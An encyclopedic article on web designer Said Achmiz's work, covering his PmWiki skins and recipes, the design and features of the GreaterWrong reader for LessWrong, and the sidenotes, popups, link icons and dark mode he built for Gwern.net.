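# Said Achmiz: Web Designer, Developer and LessWrong Participant

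## Who Said Achmiz is and his software for PmWiki

Said Achmiz is a web designer and developer and a long-time participant in LessWrong, a public forum on reasoning, artificial intelligence and related subjects. Most of his published work falls into three areas. He designed the themes and wrote much of the browser code for GreaterWrong, an independent website for reading LessWrong. He also developed much of the design and browser code of Gwern.net, the writer Gwern Branwen's website, and he makes and maintains add-ons for PmWiki, a program for running wikis. He wrote posts and comments on LessWrong as SaidAchmiz until the moderators banned him.

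### Background and terms

The rationalist community is a loose network of readers and writers that grew up around LessWrong and related blogs. LessWrong 2.0 is the rebuilt site and software that replaced the original forum, and GreaterWrong reads data from it. Gwern.net is a separate site, Branwen's personal one. An interviewer whom Achmiz quoted in a LessWrong post described Branwen as "a pseudonymous researcher and writer".

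Nearly all of Achmiz's work concerns the front end of websites, the part that the reader sees and uses, rather than the server and database behind it. A page reaches the browser as HTML, which is text with marks for headings, links and so on. Two other languages, CSS and JavaScript, control the page's appearance and its behaviour in the browser, such as what happens when the reader clicks something. An API is a defined way for one program to request data or actions from another. For instance, a bookmarking site's API lets somebody else's program fetch a user's bookmarks without having to extract them from the site's pages.

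Timing matters too, above all for Gwern.net. Work done at compile time, when the author's software builds a page, happens once, before anyone visits. Work done at run time, when the reader's browser displays the page, has to be repeated on every reader's machine, but the code can then respond to the width of the window or the movement of the mouse.

The public record of his work consists of project credits, code repositories, forum posts and the accounts of people who worked with him. Achmiz says little about himself in it. His profile page on the PmWiki site, *Said Achmiz*, opens with "Hi" and then lists software. His profile on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, has no biography, only a pinned link to "An alternative frontend for LessWrong 2.0", which is under another developer's account. Neither profile mentions a profession, any training or a client, so the description "web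 designer and developer" is based on what he has published.

### PmWiki and its skins

PmWiki is software for building and maintaining a website collaboratively. Its pages look like ordinary web pages with an "Edit" link, and people can change them without knowing HTML or CSS. It is written in PHP and runs on the web server. Administrators can extend it with skins and recipes. A skin, which other software would call a theme, changes the layout, look and feel of the pages, as PmWiki's *Skins* explains. A recipe is an add-on script or a written tip for customising PmWiki, and PmWiki's *Cookbook* collects them. Installing a recipe usually means copying a file into a folder and adding a line to the wiki's configuration.

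Achmiz sorts his contributions into three lists on his profile. He made and maintains seven add-ons, contributes to and maintains another seven, and has contributed to fifteen more. The first list includes two skins, Papyrus and Vector, both released on 13 August 2017.

Vector is the more ambitious skin. It is a clone of the skin of the same name that Wikipedia adopted in 2010, and it borrows partly from Monobook, an older PmWiki skin that imitates an earlier Wikipedia look. PmWiki's *Vector* also describes a "talk page" feature modelled on Wikipedia's. A page called FlowersByBob, for example, gets a discussion page called FlowersByBob-Talk, which the skin creates automatically and ordinary page lists leave out. A reader who types the exact name of a page into the search form at the top goes straight to that page. Capital letters count, so typing the same words in lower case runs an ordinary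 search instead.

According to its release notes, Vector went through sixteen versions in the twelve days from 13 to 24 August 2017, gaining an edit form, the search form, talk pages and a layout for mobile screens. Version 0.7 added the jump box on 17 August, and a second release the same day fixed "critical vulnerabilities". The next release after 24 August came in June 2023, with bug fixes and an update for a newer version of PHP. A drop-down list of search suggestions was still on the to-do list.

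Papyrus is much simpler. It was inspired by Ian MacGregor's *Parchment*, a tan skin from 2007 with a background that imitates aged papyrus. Achmiz's skin adapts to small screens, at first by using a separate style sheet (a CSS file) for phones. According to the notes in PmWiki's *Papyrus* (2017), a new version in January 2019 merged the mobile and desktop style sheets, and a reworked editing screen followed the next day. The last listed change is a minor fix from March 2022.

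### Versioned Assets, step by step

Versioned Assets is the recipe on the first list that best shows what this kind of software does, because it solves a common problem in only about fifty lines of code, including comments.

A browser keeps a cache of images and other files from pages it has displayed, so that they load faster on a second visit. If the owner of a wiki replaces an image and the new one has the same address, the browser uses its cached copy and a returning visitor still sees the old image. PmWiki's *VersionedAssets*, first released on 13 December 2017, prevents this by changing a file's address whenever the file changes.

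Suppose an author last saved map.png at noon, universal time, on 13 December 2017. Servers commonly record the time as the number of seconds since the start of 1970, in this case 1513166400. When PmWiki writes a link to the file, the recipe adds that number to the address, which then ends in map.png?v=1513166400. If the author uploads a corrected map exactly one day later, the address ends in map.png?v=1513252800. Achmiz (2017) explained in a code comment in *versioned_assets.php* that the web server should ignore the added part and deliver map.png as usual, but the browser treats it as part of the file's unique address. The browser has nothing cached under the new address, so it downloads the corrected map. As long as the file doesn't change, its address stays the same and the browser can save time by using its cached copy.

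By default, the recipe also repeats the file's extension at the end of the link, giving map.png?v=1513252800.png, because some other PmWiki add-ons identify a file's type by the last letters of its link. An administrator who has no such add-ons can turn this off.

The recipe acts only on links that PmWiki creates from its own markup for attachments. Anyone who uses an old address, or one without the version, still reaches the file but may get a stale copy. Achmiz warned that he had not tested every combination of download settings, and that other recipes that change how attachment links work might conflict with his.

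### The other recipes he made

Gist Embed, from 25 December 2017, places a gist (a snippet of code or text on GitHub's sharing service) inside a wiki page. An earlier recipe for doing this had stopped working. Page editors can show the whole gist or only selected lines, such as 2, 5 to 7, and 15 onward, and can highlight particular lines. Normally the reader's browser runs a script that fetches the gist after the rest of the page has loaded. With one option, the server fetches the gist instead and inserts it before sending the page. Readers without JavaScript can then see the gist too, but the first load is slightly slower because the server has to wait for the gist. Pastebin Embed does a similar job for Pastebin, another site for sharing text.

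Achmiz's Hyphenopoly recipe of August 2020 consists of instructions and configuration for installing another developer's JavaScript package, which hyphenates words at the ends of lines. Achmiz argued that some browsers could not hyphenate at all and that the rest used inferior methods. An older recipe, JustHyp, did the same job, but it failed on recent versions of PHP and depended on jQuery, a general-purpose JavaScript library that made it heavy. By default, the new recipe hyphenates English paragraphs and lists, and the instructions explain how to extend it to other languages and other parts of the page.

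Pm Pinboard API, released on 9 January 2018, is a recipe for programmers only and does nothing by itself. It lets developers of other recipes use the API of Pinboard, a social bookmarking site, without handling its details. They name an action and supply its parameters, and the library sends the request and returns either the answer in a form that PHP can use or a description of the error. The four actions that alter a user's data (adding and deleting bookmarks, renaming and deleting tags) are off until a developer turns them on, according to PmWiki's *Pm Pinboard API*. The library also enforces minimum waits between requests and can reuse a stored answer for five minutes or longer instead of sending another request.

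### Recipes he took over

A volunteer project like the Cookbook accumulates recipes whose authors have left, and these may need repair as PHP changes. Much of Achmiz's second list consists of such repairs. On 27 March 2019 he announced on PmWiki's *MathJax Talk* that the previous maintainer of the MathJax recipe seemed to have been missing for eight years, that he was recording himself as maintainer, and that users should send him their bug reports. He posted nearly the same notice on PmWiki's *Footnotes-Talk*, where the absence had lasted fifteen years. He also implemented a user's suggestion from August 2018 to group the footnotes in their own container so that a site could style them as one block.

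The MathJax recipe lets authors write mathematical formulas in TeX, the notation mathematicians generally use. Achmiz signed three entries in its release notes, all from March 2019. The first describes a fix for newer versions of PHP, the second a fix for a fault on some systems, and the third a change that lets a wiki load the MathJax package from a shared network of servers instead of its own disk. He thanked a user, Walter Keller, for suggesting the last change and supplying its code. PmWiki's *MathJax* lists no release after that month.

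Six years later, in July 2025, the recipe came up on the project's mailing list. A user, Christopher Pinon, asked for the current way to put formulas into a wiki, and PmWiki's lead developer, Petko Yotov, recommended MathJax because "the maintainer Said is an active administrator and can assist if needed". Pinon (2025), in *Current recommendation for inserting LaTeX markup?*, replied that he had tried the recipe with the version of MathJax it was designed for and that it did not work at all, "unless I missed something obvious". He saw no error message and could not tell what was wrong. In the end he added a few lines to his configuration that loaded the newer MathJax 3 directly. The exchange is good evidence of Achmiz's standing in the project but weaker evidence about the recipe, since it describes one user's undiagnosed failure. Still, a recipe built for an outdated version of MathJax was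 bound to need more maintenance over time.

Toggle has a longer history, dating from March 2009, when it merged two earlier scripts. It adds a link or button that lets readers show or hide part of a page. PmWiki's *Toggle* names Achmiz as the maintainer and lists a major rewrite in November 2017, a fix for a critical security flaw in October 2018 and an overhaul in June 2022 that made the recipe compatible with PHP 8. The entries are unsigned, so they don't show who made each change. Some faults remained after the overhaul. On PmWiki's *Toggle Talk*, a user reported that the option to start with an element hidden no longer worked in sidebars, and another report described coding errors in the June 2022 version. Two releases in January 2025 fixed PHP errors, but their notes do not mention the sidebar problem.

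Smart Quotes, by contrast, had not been abandoned. Achmiz took its code, which turns straight quotation marks into curly ones, from a larger recipe, MarkupExtensions, and published it separately on 30 December 2017. It covers ten national styles. "All credit goes to that recipe's author/contributors", he wrote in PmWiki's *SmartQuotes* (2017), and on his profile he lists it among the things he contributes to, although he created the separate recipe. The other three on the list are Fractions Plus, which adds simple markup for fractions; FileAttachList, which adds a list of files ready to attach to the editing screen; and a bookmarklet (a small script that runs from a browser's bookmarks) for copying links, selected text and tags from other pages into a wiki.

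It is hard to say how many wikis use this software. Users can add their names to an add-on's page, but such voluntary counts miss most users. Thirteen users are recorded for Toggle and seven for Footnotes, both of which Achmiz inherited, and none for Versioned Assets, Gist Embed or Hyphenopoly. The Vector skin has at least one outside user, the Philtech Wiki, which is listed with a note to that effect among the commercial sites in PmWiki's directory.

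The fifteen add-ons on his third list range from a page counter to tools for moving pages and for writing in Markdown, a simple markup language. He recommended installing five of them (Section Edit, Handy Table of Contents, Media Categories, DictIndex and Http Variables) alongside Vector to get closer to the experience of Wikipedia. At least some of his changes to these five probably came out of his work on the skin, though the profile gives no details of what he changed. The lists are also incomplete. In November 2017 he signed an update to a recipe for a button that inserts footnotes (PmWiki, 2015), which is not on any of them.

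### ReadTheSequences.com

Achmiz is also credited for work on the web version of *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, a 2015 ebook by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky is a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published the book. It collects 333 essays from the Sequences, a series of blog posts that appeared on LessWrong and another blog, Overcoming Bias, between 2006 and 2009. GreaterWrong's *Rationality* describes it as a long introduction to the formative ideas behind LessWrong and a large part of the effective altruism community, people who try to work out how to do the most good. Anyone can read the book in a browser at ReadTheSequences.com or download the whole site to read offline. Yudkowsky's *About this Site* (2015) lists the "HTML version by Said Achmiz" and also credits him with the new layout and design of the site's glossary, whose text is by Rob Bensinger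 and community contributors.

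## GreaterWrong, an alternative way to read LessWrong

Unlike ReadTheSequences.com, which presents a finished book, GreaterWrong gives access to the whole forum. People can use it to read, vote, comment and post on LessWrong without opening LessWrong itself. Its creator goes by saturn on the old forum and clone of saturn on LessWrong 2.0. In the site's announcement on 19 February 2018, *An alternative way to browse LessWrong 2.0*, saturn (2018) promised speed "even on low-end computers and phones", an archive for finding the best posts of past years, and threads that always show every comment.

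### How it works

GreaterWrong has its own server but no posts or accounts of its own. When a reader opens a post, the server requests the text and comments through LessWrong's API, builds a web page and sends it to the reader's browser. The API uses GraphQL, a query language in which a program specifies exactly which data to return. When a reader writes a comment on GreaterWrong, the server sends it to LessWrong through the same API. Both sites therefore show the same discussions, and an account created on one works on the other.

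To log in, the reader types a LessWrong username and password into GreaterWrong, whose server keeps the password in memory just long enough to forward it to LessWrong. LessWrong checks it and returns an authentication token, a string of characters that stands in for the password until it expires after three months. GreaterWrong at first kept using expired tokens, and one user who tried to comment got only the message "LW2 server reports: not allowed". After a fix, the site asked people with old tokens to log in again.

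GreaterWrong can do only what the API allows. LessWrong limits how far a program can skip back through recent comments, because such requests can become very slow. A GreaterWrong reader who pages back past about 2,000 comments therefore gets an error. LessWrong can also change the API. When it moved to a more standard syntax, the notice *Upcoming api changes upgrading to open crud syntax* gave outside developers a few days with a test version before the main site switched. There was also no proper documentation at the launch. In the longer discussion of *An alternative way to browse LessWrong 2.0* on the new forum, a commenter advised would-be developers to read the source code of either site and watch what the browser requested.

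### Who did what

The launch post thanks Achmiz "for designing the themes and writing much of the frontend JavaScript", while saturn wrote the server program in Common Lisp. The word "much" implies that saturn or others wrote some of the browser code. When a user asked who had made the brutalist theme, Achmiz replied that he had made every theme and done all of the site's design, except for the grey theme, which began as style changes that the same user had posted and Achmiz then refined.

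Replies on GreaterWrong sit inside the comments they answer, in boxes that can be white or grey. Styling the white and grey boxes separately takes long chains of CSS rules for the different depths of nesting, which a PHP script generates. Achmiz pointed out the script to gjm, a user who had written some style changes of his own but had not wanted to write the chains by hand.

*Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*, the post that announced Achmiz's ban from LessWrong, quotes the user Benquo, who found him annoying but called him "a leading contributor to GreaterWrong, which makes this site more usable".

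### The releases of 2018

GreaterWrong offered six themes at first: default, dark, grey, ultramodern, simple and brutalist. gjm thought the brutalist theme was a joke, but Achmiz said that several people had told him they liked it best. He thought the disagreement clearly showed why a site should offer options. He had made the dark theme because somebody asked for one.

Posts announcing new features followed on 27 March, 7 April, 28 May and 1 October. The April release added an inbox, with a red envelope beside the user's name to signal new replies. The full stop and comma keys, which had moved the reader between new comments in a thread since launch, now also moved through lists of posts, where Enter opened the selected one. Readers could choose the date and time after which a comment counted as new, as they already could on the blog Slate Star Codex. A compact view fitted many more comments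 into a list by truncating each one until the reader hovered over it.

Much of the May release was for phones, including a new editor for posts and comments and the ability to choose a theme. It also added private messages, separate pages for individual comment threads, and a way to sort a user's posts by karma, LessWrong's vote-based score. Changes to the server code made pages load much faster. The release included an eighth theme, Classic Less Wrong, which copied the look of the original forum as closely as possible. The seventh, based on ReadTheSequences.com, had been added some time between the launch and this release.

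The ninth theme, Less, came in October and was inspired by the new LessWrong. The same release added a view for the Alignment Forum, a forum for AI alignment research whose posts also appear on LessWrong. Clicking a small "AF" icon beside one of these posts opened a list of all of them. A member of the LessWrong team thanked the developers, because some Alignment Forum users preferred GreaterWrong.

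The Less theme also had a problem with italics. On one reader's Windows laptop, the strokes of italic letters collided at some zoom levels but looked normal at others. The theme's body text used Source Serif Pro, a free Adobe typeface. Its italic had not been officially released when GreaterWrong adopted the typeface, so one of the developers had built the font files from Adobe's source code. Rebuilding the font from the latest source didn't help, and the developer could only suggest another theme until Adobe fixed the problem.

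### The theme tweaker

The theme tweaker lets readers invert the colours of any theme and adjust saturation, brightness, contrast and hue. It first appeared on the desktop site in 2018 and reached phones with the October release. One of the developers published a few settings that looked good, including the grey theme with inverted colours, 70% brightness, 30% saturation and hue rotated to 205 degrees.

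Somebody might choose those numbers to get a dark page without the harshness of pure white letters on black. A screen colour is made up of amounts of red, green and blue, each from 0 to 255, and inversion subtracts each amount from 255. If inversion comes first, as the order of the controls suggests, black text at 0 becomes white at 255, and the brightness setting then lowers it to about 179, a soft grey. A white area becomes black and stays black.

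Changing the saturation and hue affects only the coloured parts. The grey theme had red titles on its front page, which gjm disliked. Inversion turns pure red into cyan, at 180 degrees on the colour wheel. Rotating the hue by 205 degrees takes it past the full circle to 25 degrees, roughly orange, and cutting the saturation to 30% dulls it to a brownish shade. So the titles keep a warm colour on the dark page instead of turning bright blue-green.

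The user Elo called the tweaker amazing but asked whether it had to change the colours of pictures too. It did, so anyone who inverted a theme also saw photographs as negatives. The developer agreed that this was a flaw and put it on the to-do list below several other features, since avoiding it would have made the code considerably more complex. (Gwern.net has a dark mode of its own.)

### Objections and replies

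Passwords caused the most serious worry. On the old forum, the user Gunslinger asked whether LessWrong had handed over its database. saturn replied that GreaterWrong had no special access and explained how it forwarded passwords. On the new forum, another user trusted saturn but worried that people would start routinely typing their LessWrong passwords into other people's sites. saturn shared the concern and hoped to adopt OAuth, a standard that lets one site authorise another without revealing the password. A LessWrong developer expected this to be possible within months and advised caution until then. The objection was sound because users still have to trust whoever runs the server, even if keeping passwords in memory only briefly limits the damage from a later break-in.

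Gunslinger also thought a second site wasted effort and asked why saturn didn't improve LessWrong 2.0 instead. saturn answered that the two sites followed very different philosophies of web development, so some of GreaterWrong's features would have been hard to build inside the LessWrong code. Another user, Error, added that the people best at running a service may not be the best at designing its interface, and that competition between interfaces spreads good features. Habryka, who led the LessWrong 2.0 team, agreed. He said he had learned "quite a few things" from GreaterWrong's design and expected LessWrong's interface to be significantly better as a result.

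His colleague Raemon said his favourite feature was the automatic table of contents, which the LessWrong team had been planning for a while but hadn't yet built. The team left the launch post on LessWrong's front page, although it went slightly against the guidelines, partly to encourage competition with its own design.

Users complained in more detail about the site's appearance. gjm found the text rather large, the titles far too bold and the margins inside the comment boxes too narrow, though he admitted that his preference for small text was eccentric. He also disliked light text on a dark background because thin strokes became hard to read. A member of the LessWrong team found that the simple theme's grey background left too little contrast. Achmiz asked both what devices they were using, since he had found that differences between screens often explained such reactions. He pointed gjm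 to the other themes and later to the tweaker.

He also encouraged dissatisfied readers to write their own CSS and share it on a public site, from which anyone with the Stylish browser extension could apply it. gjm did so, and Achmiz recommended the result to people who shared gjm's objections. gjm later warned that since January 2017 Stylish had been sending its owner's servers every address its users visited. GreaterWrong now has buttons for changing the text size, but according to its About page they don't work in Firefox, which was gjm's browser.

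GreaterWrong's method of casting strong votes, which count for more than ordinary ones, also drew criticism. It required a double-click, which a member of the LessWrong team found confusing because web pages rarely use one. The developer who replied had found double-clicking intuitive, and it was also easy to support across browsers. On phones, LessWrong let users click once for an ordinary vote, again for a strong one and a third time to remove it. The critic suspected that a short delay before GreaterWrong showed the vote added to the confusion, and suggested adding a tooltip to the button.

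### Many tabs or one page

One commenter attributed the difference between LessWrong 2.0 and GreaterWrong to two reading habits. "Click-happy" people stay on one page and open parts of it, which suits LessWrong 2.0. "Tab-happy" people open twenty links in separate tabs and then read them slowly, so they want every page to load in full and don't care how smoothly it changes afterwards. The commenter was in the second group and guessed that Achmiz was too.

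Much of GreaterWrong's design serves this second group. Its server sends finished pages, and readers can see all the comments in a long thread without clicking to load more. A LessWrong developer accepted the distinction, agreed that the main site was meant for browsing on a single page, and was glad that the other kind of reader had an alternative. He also asked which of LessWrong's links or loading times were causing trouble, since many such problems would be easy to fix.

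### Backlinks and the present state

In 2019 GreaterWrong added backlinks at the request of Wei Dai, a long-standing LessWrong contributor. Below a post, the site lists later posts and comments that link to it, so a reader who finds an old argument can see who took it up. The list below the launch announcement, for example, includes all four of the 2018 release posts and a comment from November 2023. The lists are still growing, and the one below *[Meta] New moderation tools and moderation guidelines*, an early LessWrong 2.0 post, has an entry from 30 May 2026. Gwern.net also has backlinks.

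GreaterWrong now serves LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum (the effective altruism community's main discussion site) and Arbital (a former site for explanatory articles). clone of saturn announced the Arbital viewer. Bloom writes in *GreaterWrong Meta*, an entry in LessWrong's wiki, that clone of saturn and Achmiz maintain GreaterWrong independently of the main project, but doesn't say how they divide the work. The About page still lists nine themes. For questions, it gives a general address and saturn's nickname in a chat channel, so saturn appears to run the site from day to day.

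Both active forums have recently rebuilt their software, which could have cut off GreaterWrong because it depends on their APIs. LessWrong moved to NextJS, a framework for web applications, in 2025. One explanation given in the discussion of *LessWrong is migrating hosting providers (report bugs!)* was that AI systems could more easily help with NextJS applications than with LessWrong's unusual mixture of older tools. GreaterWrong still displays new LessWrong posts after the move.

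The Effective Altruism Forum long ran on the same code as LessWrong, but it is moving to a new codebase. In *EA Forum Update*, Etherington (2026) announced on 29 June that the new home page, post page and a few simpler pages were live. These pages accounted for a little over 80% of traffic, and Etherington expected the rest to take another 12 to 18 months. GreaterWrong displays *EA Forum Update*, so it could still load forum posts after this first stage. On 10 July, a commenter, Lorenzo Buonanno, mentioned GreaterWrong's version as a way for AI programs to read the forum when the forum's own pages blocked them.

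The later stages could still cause problems. In August a user named Hazem could no longer copy posts from the forum to LessWrong. At Hazem's request, an AI model investigated and traced the fault to requests that went to the new code when only the old code could answer them. Nobody in that discussion reported a similar fault in GreaterWrong. But GreaterWrong also needs its requests to reach software that can answer them, so its developers may have to adapt it as the forum retires the old code.

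## The design and browser code of Gwern.net

Branwen's essays on Gwern.net can run to tens of thousands of words, with hundreds of links and long notes, which makes them hard to present well on a web page. In *Design Of This Website*, Branwen credits Achmiz with much of the site's design, JavaScript and CSS. He dates this work from 2017 to "202?".

### Who built what

Branwen writes his essays in Markdown. Pandoc and Hakyll, two programs by other people, compile them into web pages with the help of many programs he wrote. Some of these produce annotations, which give the title, author, date and a summary or excerpt of a linked work. Branwen writes some annotations by hand and collects others automatically from sources such as arXiv, a repository of research papers.

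Achmiz's code mostly runs in the reader's browser. Branwen lists him as the sole author of sidenotes.js, which puts notes in the margin, and image-focus.js, which enlarges images when clicked and can show a page's images as a slideshow. Branwen credits the popups to Achmiz and another developer, Shawn Presser, without saying who did what, but his *'JS' directory*, a list of links about JavaScript, credits only Achmiz for popups.js.

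Most of these features serve what Branwen calls semantic zoom. A reader can stop at an essay's abstract, skim its headings, open a collapsed section, or preview a cited paper and then read it in full. Going one level deeper should take as little effort as possible. The text is still readable without JavaScript.

Achmiz still seems to be working on the site. The unofficial *Codebase Documentation for gwern.net*, which describes the code as of 8 February 2026, credits him with the front end and says he and Branwen constantly update the repository. Its author drafted it with AI agents, checked it by hand and warns that mistakes remain. For example, it wrongly says both men have developed the code since 2009, but Branwen credits Achmiz only from 2017. It also doesn't attribute individual changes, so it is weak evidence of how much Achmiz has done lately.

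### The first changes

Branwen's *Changelog*, a monthly list of additions to the site, first credits Achmiz in January 2019. That month he added collapsible sections and more varied headings, and replaced the site's typeface. He followed with image-focus.js in February and sidenotes.js in March.

The site had used Baskerville, which looked bad on some screens. The version from Google Fonts, a free service, lacked many features and slowed pages down because the browser had to contact another server. Achmiz persuaded Branwen to use Adobe's Source typefaces and serve them from Gwern.net itself. They took the latest files from Adobe, because Google's copies were outdated and incomplete, and removed the characters the site didn't need. The most complex pages still load about half a megabyte of fonts, but pages look much the same on every device and have proper small capitals, which the design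 uses for emphasis.

### Sidenotes

Footnotes on a web page are usually at the end, so reading one means jumping down and back. Readers can see sidenotes with just a glance if the window is wide enough. The best-known way to make them is Tufte-CSS, a 2014 style sheet inspired by the books of the information designer Edward Tufte. A writer using it puts each note inside the paragraph it belongs to, and CSS moves the note into the right margin. This is fast and needs no JavaScript.

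It didn't suit Gwern.net. A plugin Branwen tried for converting his notes to this format deleted any quotations, lists or other blocks inside them. Long notes close together caused another problem. Suppose two references are three lines apart and the first note is twenty lines tall. With only one margin, the second note must either overlap the first or start seventeen lines below its reference. With two margins, it can go on the other side, level with its reference.

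At run time, Achmiz's script finds the notes that Pandoc has placed at the end of the page, copies them into the margins and positions them to limit overlaps while keeping each one near its reference. It partly hides very long notes until the reader clicks. When the reader points at a note, the script highlights its reference too. In a narrow window, notes pop up instead when the reader points at their numbers. Branwen's showpiece is his annotated edition of the novel *Radiance*, whose notes are too many and too long for the simpler method.

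The script has drawbacks, which Branwen sets out in *Sidenotes In Web Design*. The browser has to load it, copy the notes and rearrange the page, and readers can see this happening. It also has occasional bugs. In October 2020, for example, notes from collapsed sections still took up space in the margin. The current version hides them, according to *sidenotes js*, a page of the unofficial guide. Branwen recommends the Tufte-CSS approach to most people and a script like Achmiz's to those who use notes heavily, which seems reasonable.

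Some readers found the notes distracting. One disliked having to scan both sides of the page and suggested fading each note until the reader pointed at it. One developer replied that this would defeat the purpose, which was to let people read a note by moving only their eyes. It is hard to keep many notes unobtrusive while making them all readable at a glance. The same reader wanted stronger highlighting of references, while others had complained that it was already too strong.

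In August 2022 the numbered notes moved to the right margin only, as this reader had wanted. The left margin now holds short, unnumbered summaries of paragraphs, so each page runs from summary to detail, left to right. The change made pages tidier but removed the extra room for notes, which had been one of the script's advantages over Tufte-CSS.

### Popups

Before 2019, Branwen put citations into tooltips, the small labels that browsers show when the reader points at a link. Tooltips can hold only plain text, without italics or links, and don't work on phones. In July 2019 Achmiz wrote a script that showed a Wikipedia article's introduction in a box when the reader pointed at a link to the article. The script requested the introduction through Wikipedia's API.

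Branwen wanted the same for papers and other sites, many of which had no suitable API. The general version, popups.js, came in August. For this version, Branwen's software collected the annotations at compile time and stored each one inside its link, where the script could read it. This made pages about 10% larger.

The annotations contained links too, and at first readers couldn't preview those. Branwen solved this by inserting annotations inside annotations until there were none left to add, but this created many duplicates. If an essay linked to paper A five times, A's annotation linked to B and C, and B's linked to D and E, the page would contain five copies of each of the five annotations, 25 in all. Some pages reached 10 MB, and browsers had trouble handling them, especially on phones.

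In December 2020 Branwen reduced this to one copy of each annotation in a list at the end of the page. He then moved the list to a separate file, which made the page load quickly again but could delay the first popup. In January 2021 he and Achmiz finished giving every annotation its own file, which the browser loads only when the reader points at the link. Previews could now lead to further previews indefinitely, but a saved copy of a page no longer contained everything a reader might open from it, a drawback Branwen had hoped to avoid.

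Branwen tried to store the introductions of Wikipedia articles with the other annotations, but after about a week he had some 100 MB of them, and they kept linking to more articles. He gave up, and Achmiz built a new version that fetched articles from Wikipedia on demand, as his first script had done, but with working links.

A smaller problem was that a popup's text could appear before its picture. The text usually arrives within 50 milliseconds, but the popup waits about half a second before opening, in case the pointer is only passing over the link. Achmiz rewrote the system so that the browser assembles the popup out of sight during this delay, and the popup is now normally complete when it opens. The *Changelog* records a rewrite of this kind in May 2022 and notes that the speed no longer depended on the page's length.

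Branwen counts the March 2023 popup system as at least the seventh, but the *Changelog* already uses "7th" for the new Wikipedia popups of March 2021, and calls the version from two months earlier the "final reimplementation". The number depends on what counts as a new system. The popups took years of repeated redesign, and much of the difficulty was finding the right place to store the annotations.

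Achmiz also let readers move popups, pin them in place and resize them. As *Site Help* explains, pressing "a" makes a popup fill the left half of the screen, "d" the right half and "f" the whole screen. Branwen thought Achmiz went "a little overboard" and compared the result to Windows 95. Readers who dislike popups can turn them off.

### Link icons

Many links on Gwern.net end in a tiny icon that shows what they lead to, such as a PDF, a Wikipedia article or a paper from a particular laboratory. At first each icon had its own CSS rule, which matched a pattern in the link's address. This is the usual method and works well for a few icons, but by the time Achmiz replaced it, the site had rules for about 160 kinds of link.

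However, several rules could match the same link. For example, the rules for PDFs, arXiv and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, can all apply to a PDF of a DeepMind paper on arXiv. Its address contains arXiv's name and may end in ".pdf", and Branwen adds "#deepmind" to the end of such addresses to mark where the research came from. CSS settles such conflicts partly by how specific each rule is, which may produce the wrong icon. Branwen could add an exception, such as "PDF but not arXiv", but each exception made that rule more specific and could interfere with other rules. The browser also had to test every link against every rule.

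Achmiz replaced them with one list of questions in a fixed order:

1. Does the address contain "deepmind"? If so, use the DeepMind icon and stop.
2. If not, is it on arXiv? If so, use the arXiv icon and stop.
3. If not, is it a PDF? If so, use the PDF icon.

The example gets the DeepMind icon at the first question, so its answer to the others does not matter. An arXiv PDF from another laboratory gets the arXiv icon at the second question, and an ordinary PDF reaches the third. Reordering the questions is enough to change the priorities. Achmiz believed the approach was new for link icons, though ordered rules of this kind are common elsewhere in programming.

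His first version, written in JavaScript, ran in the browser and showed that the idea worked. Since each link's icon was the same for every reader, Branwen then rewrote the list in Haskell, a programming language, to run at compile time. His software now writes the icon's name and type into each link, and the browser only has to display the icon. Every time he builds the site, the software also checks the rules against sample addresses and stops if any gets the wrong icon. The *Changelog* dates the rewrite to February 2022 and reports over 220 new icons. The total later reached about 500, which would have been very hard to manage with the old rules.

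### Hyphenation and dark mode

Moving work to compile time did not always help. Gwern.net at first used Hyphenopoly, the JavaScript package for which Achmiz also wrote a PmWiki recipe, because Chrome on desktop computers couldn't hyphenate. In October 2020 Branwen switched to marking every possible break at compile time. The invisible marks made the pages' source harder to search and sometimes ended up in text that readers copied, and some screen readers pronounced them. He removed them in April 2021, when nearly all browsers had built-in hyphenation. The following year Achmiz proposed bringing Hyphenopoly back only for narrow text, where good hyphenation matters most, and it now hyphenates text in sidenotes, in popups and on phones, among other places.

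Dark mode also went through several versions. In April 2019 the site began to follow the reader's system setting. Some readers forgot they had turned dark mode on and complained that the site was dark in the daytime, so the site gained its own switch in March 2020. This version made the browser invert the colours, which slowed scrolling, and pages flashed white as they loaded. A three-month rewrite, finished that November, fixed both problems by preparing two sets of colours in advance. The switch now offers light, dark and automatic settings.

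Gwern.net's dark mode makes colour images grey to reduce their brightness, whereas GreaterWrong's theme tweaker turned photographs into negatives. For other images, such as diagrams, Gwern.net uses a machine-learning service to determine whether inverting them would help. Branwen writes of "our dark mode" and doesn't say who deserves credit for which parts.

Achmiz and Branwen also discussed how to hide the links in a short story that Branwen published in March 2022. Achmiz thought a two-column layout would be fairly easy, a table easy but a bad idea, and a button for hiding links harder but possible. Branwen worried that new readers would never press a button. He came up with reader mode, which hides links and most controls until the reader points at them. On the story's page, it starts automatically and ends when the reader reaches the bottom, revealing the links for a second reading.

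### Failures and disagreements

In 2021 Branwen wanted to know whether anyone used the links to search engines and the Internet Archive at the top of each popup. In a Twitter poll, 53 of 127 people said they had clicked one and found it useful, which didn't settle whether the links deserved the space. Achmiz then added an HTML feature that was supposed to notify the server of each click. It seemed to work on his own server, but on Gwern.net it recorded no clicks in more than 8,000 page views.

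That result is weak evidence about readers, because when Branwen tested the feature himself, it registered only about one in fifteen of his clicks. They next tried Google Analytics, which recorded clicks on ordinary links but none on these, and they couldn't find out why. Branwen removed the links as clutter but later restored them at the bottom of a list of similar works, where they took no space from the main preview.

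Another failure was srcset, an HTML feature that offers browsers several sizes of an image so that phones can download a smaller one. Branwen adopted it in May 2020 after much trial and error. In April 2023 Achmiz investigated a bug that had made image-focus.js enlarge the small images instead of the originals. He found that the bug had disappeared because browsers were no longer loading the small images at all. In his tests, some browsers loaded the original on a simulated phone and the small version on a desktop, the reverse of what the site intended. Branwen dropped srcset. Since July 2024 the popup code has used small thumbnails, which covers the one case where Branwen thought speed really mattered.

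Achmiz also disagreed with Branwen about decoration. Branwen was proud of a feature that tinted quotations grey, much as programmers' editors colour parts of the code, but Achmiz hated how it looked. The feature also needed constant repair, and Branwen had to mark up quotations by hand to keep it accurate. Branwen turned it off by default in February 2019 and removed it a year later.

That same month he added automatic small capitals for abbreviations such as NASA, which stand out in full capitals. Achmiz wasn't keen on these either. Branwen estimated that they at least doubled the time needed to build the site, and they added hundreds of elements to some pages. He removed them in April 2022. In both cases Achmiz's dislike coincided with a heavy maintenance burden, so it is hard to say how much his taste alone influenced the outcome.

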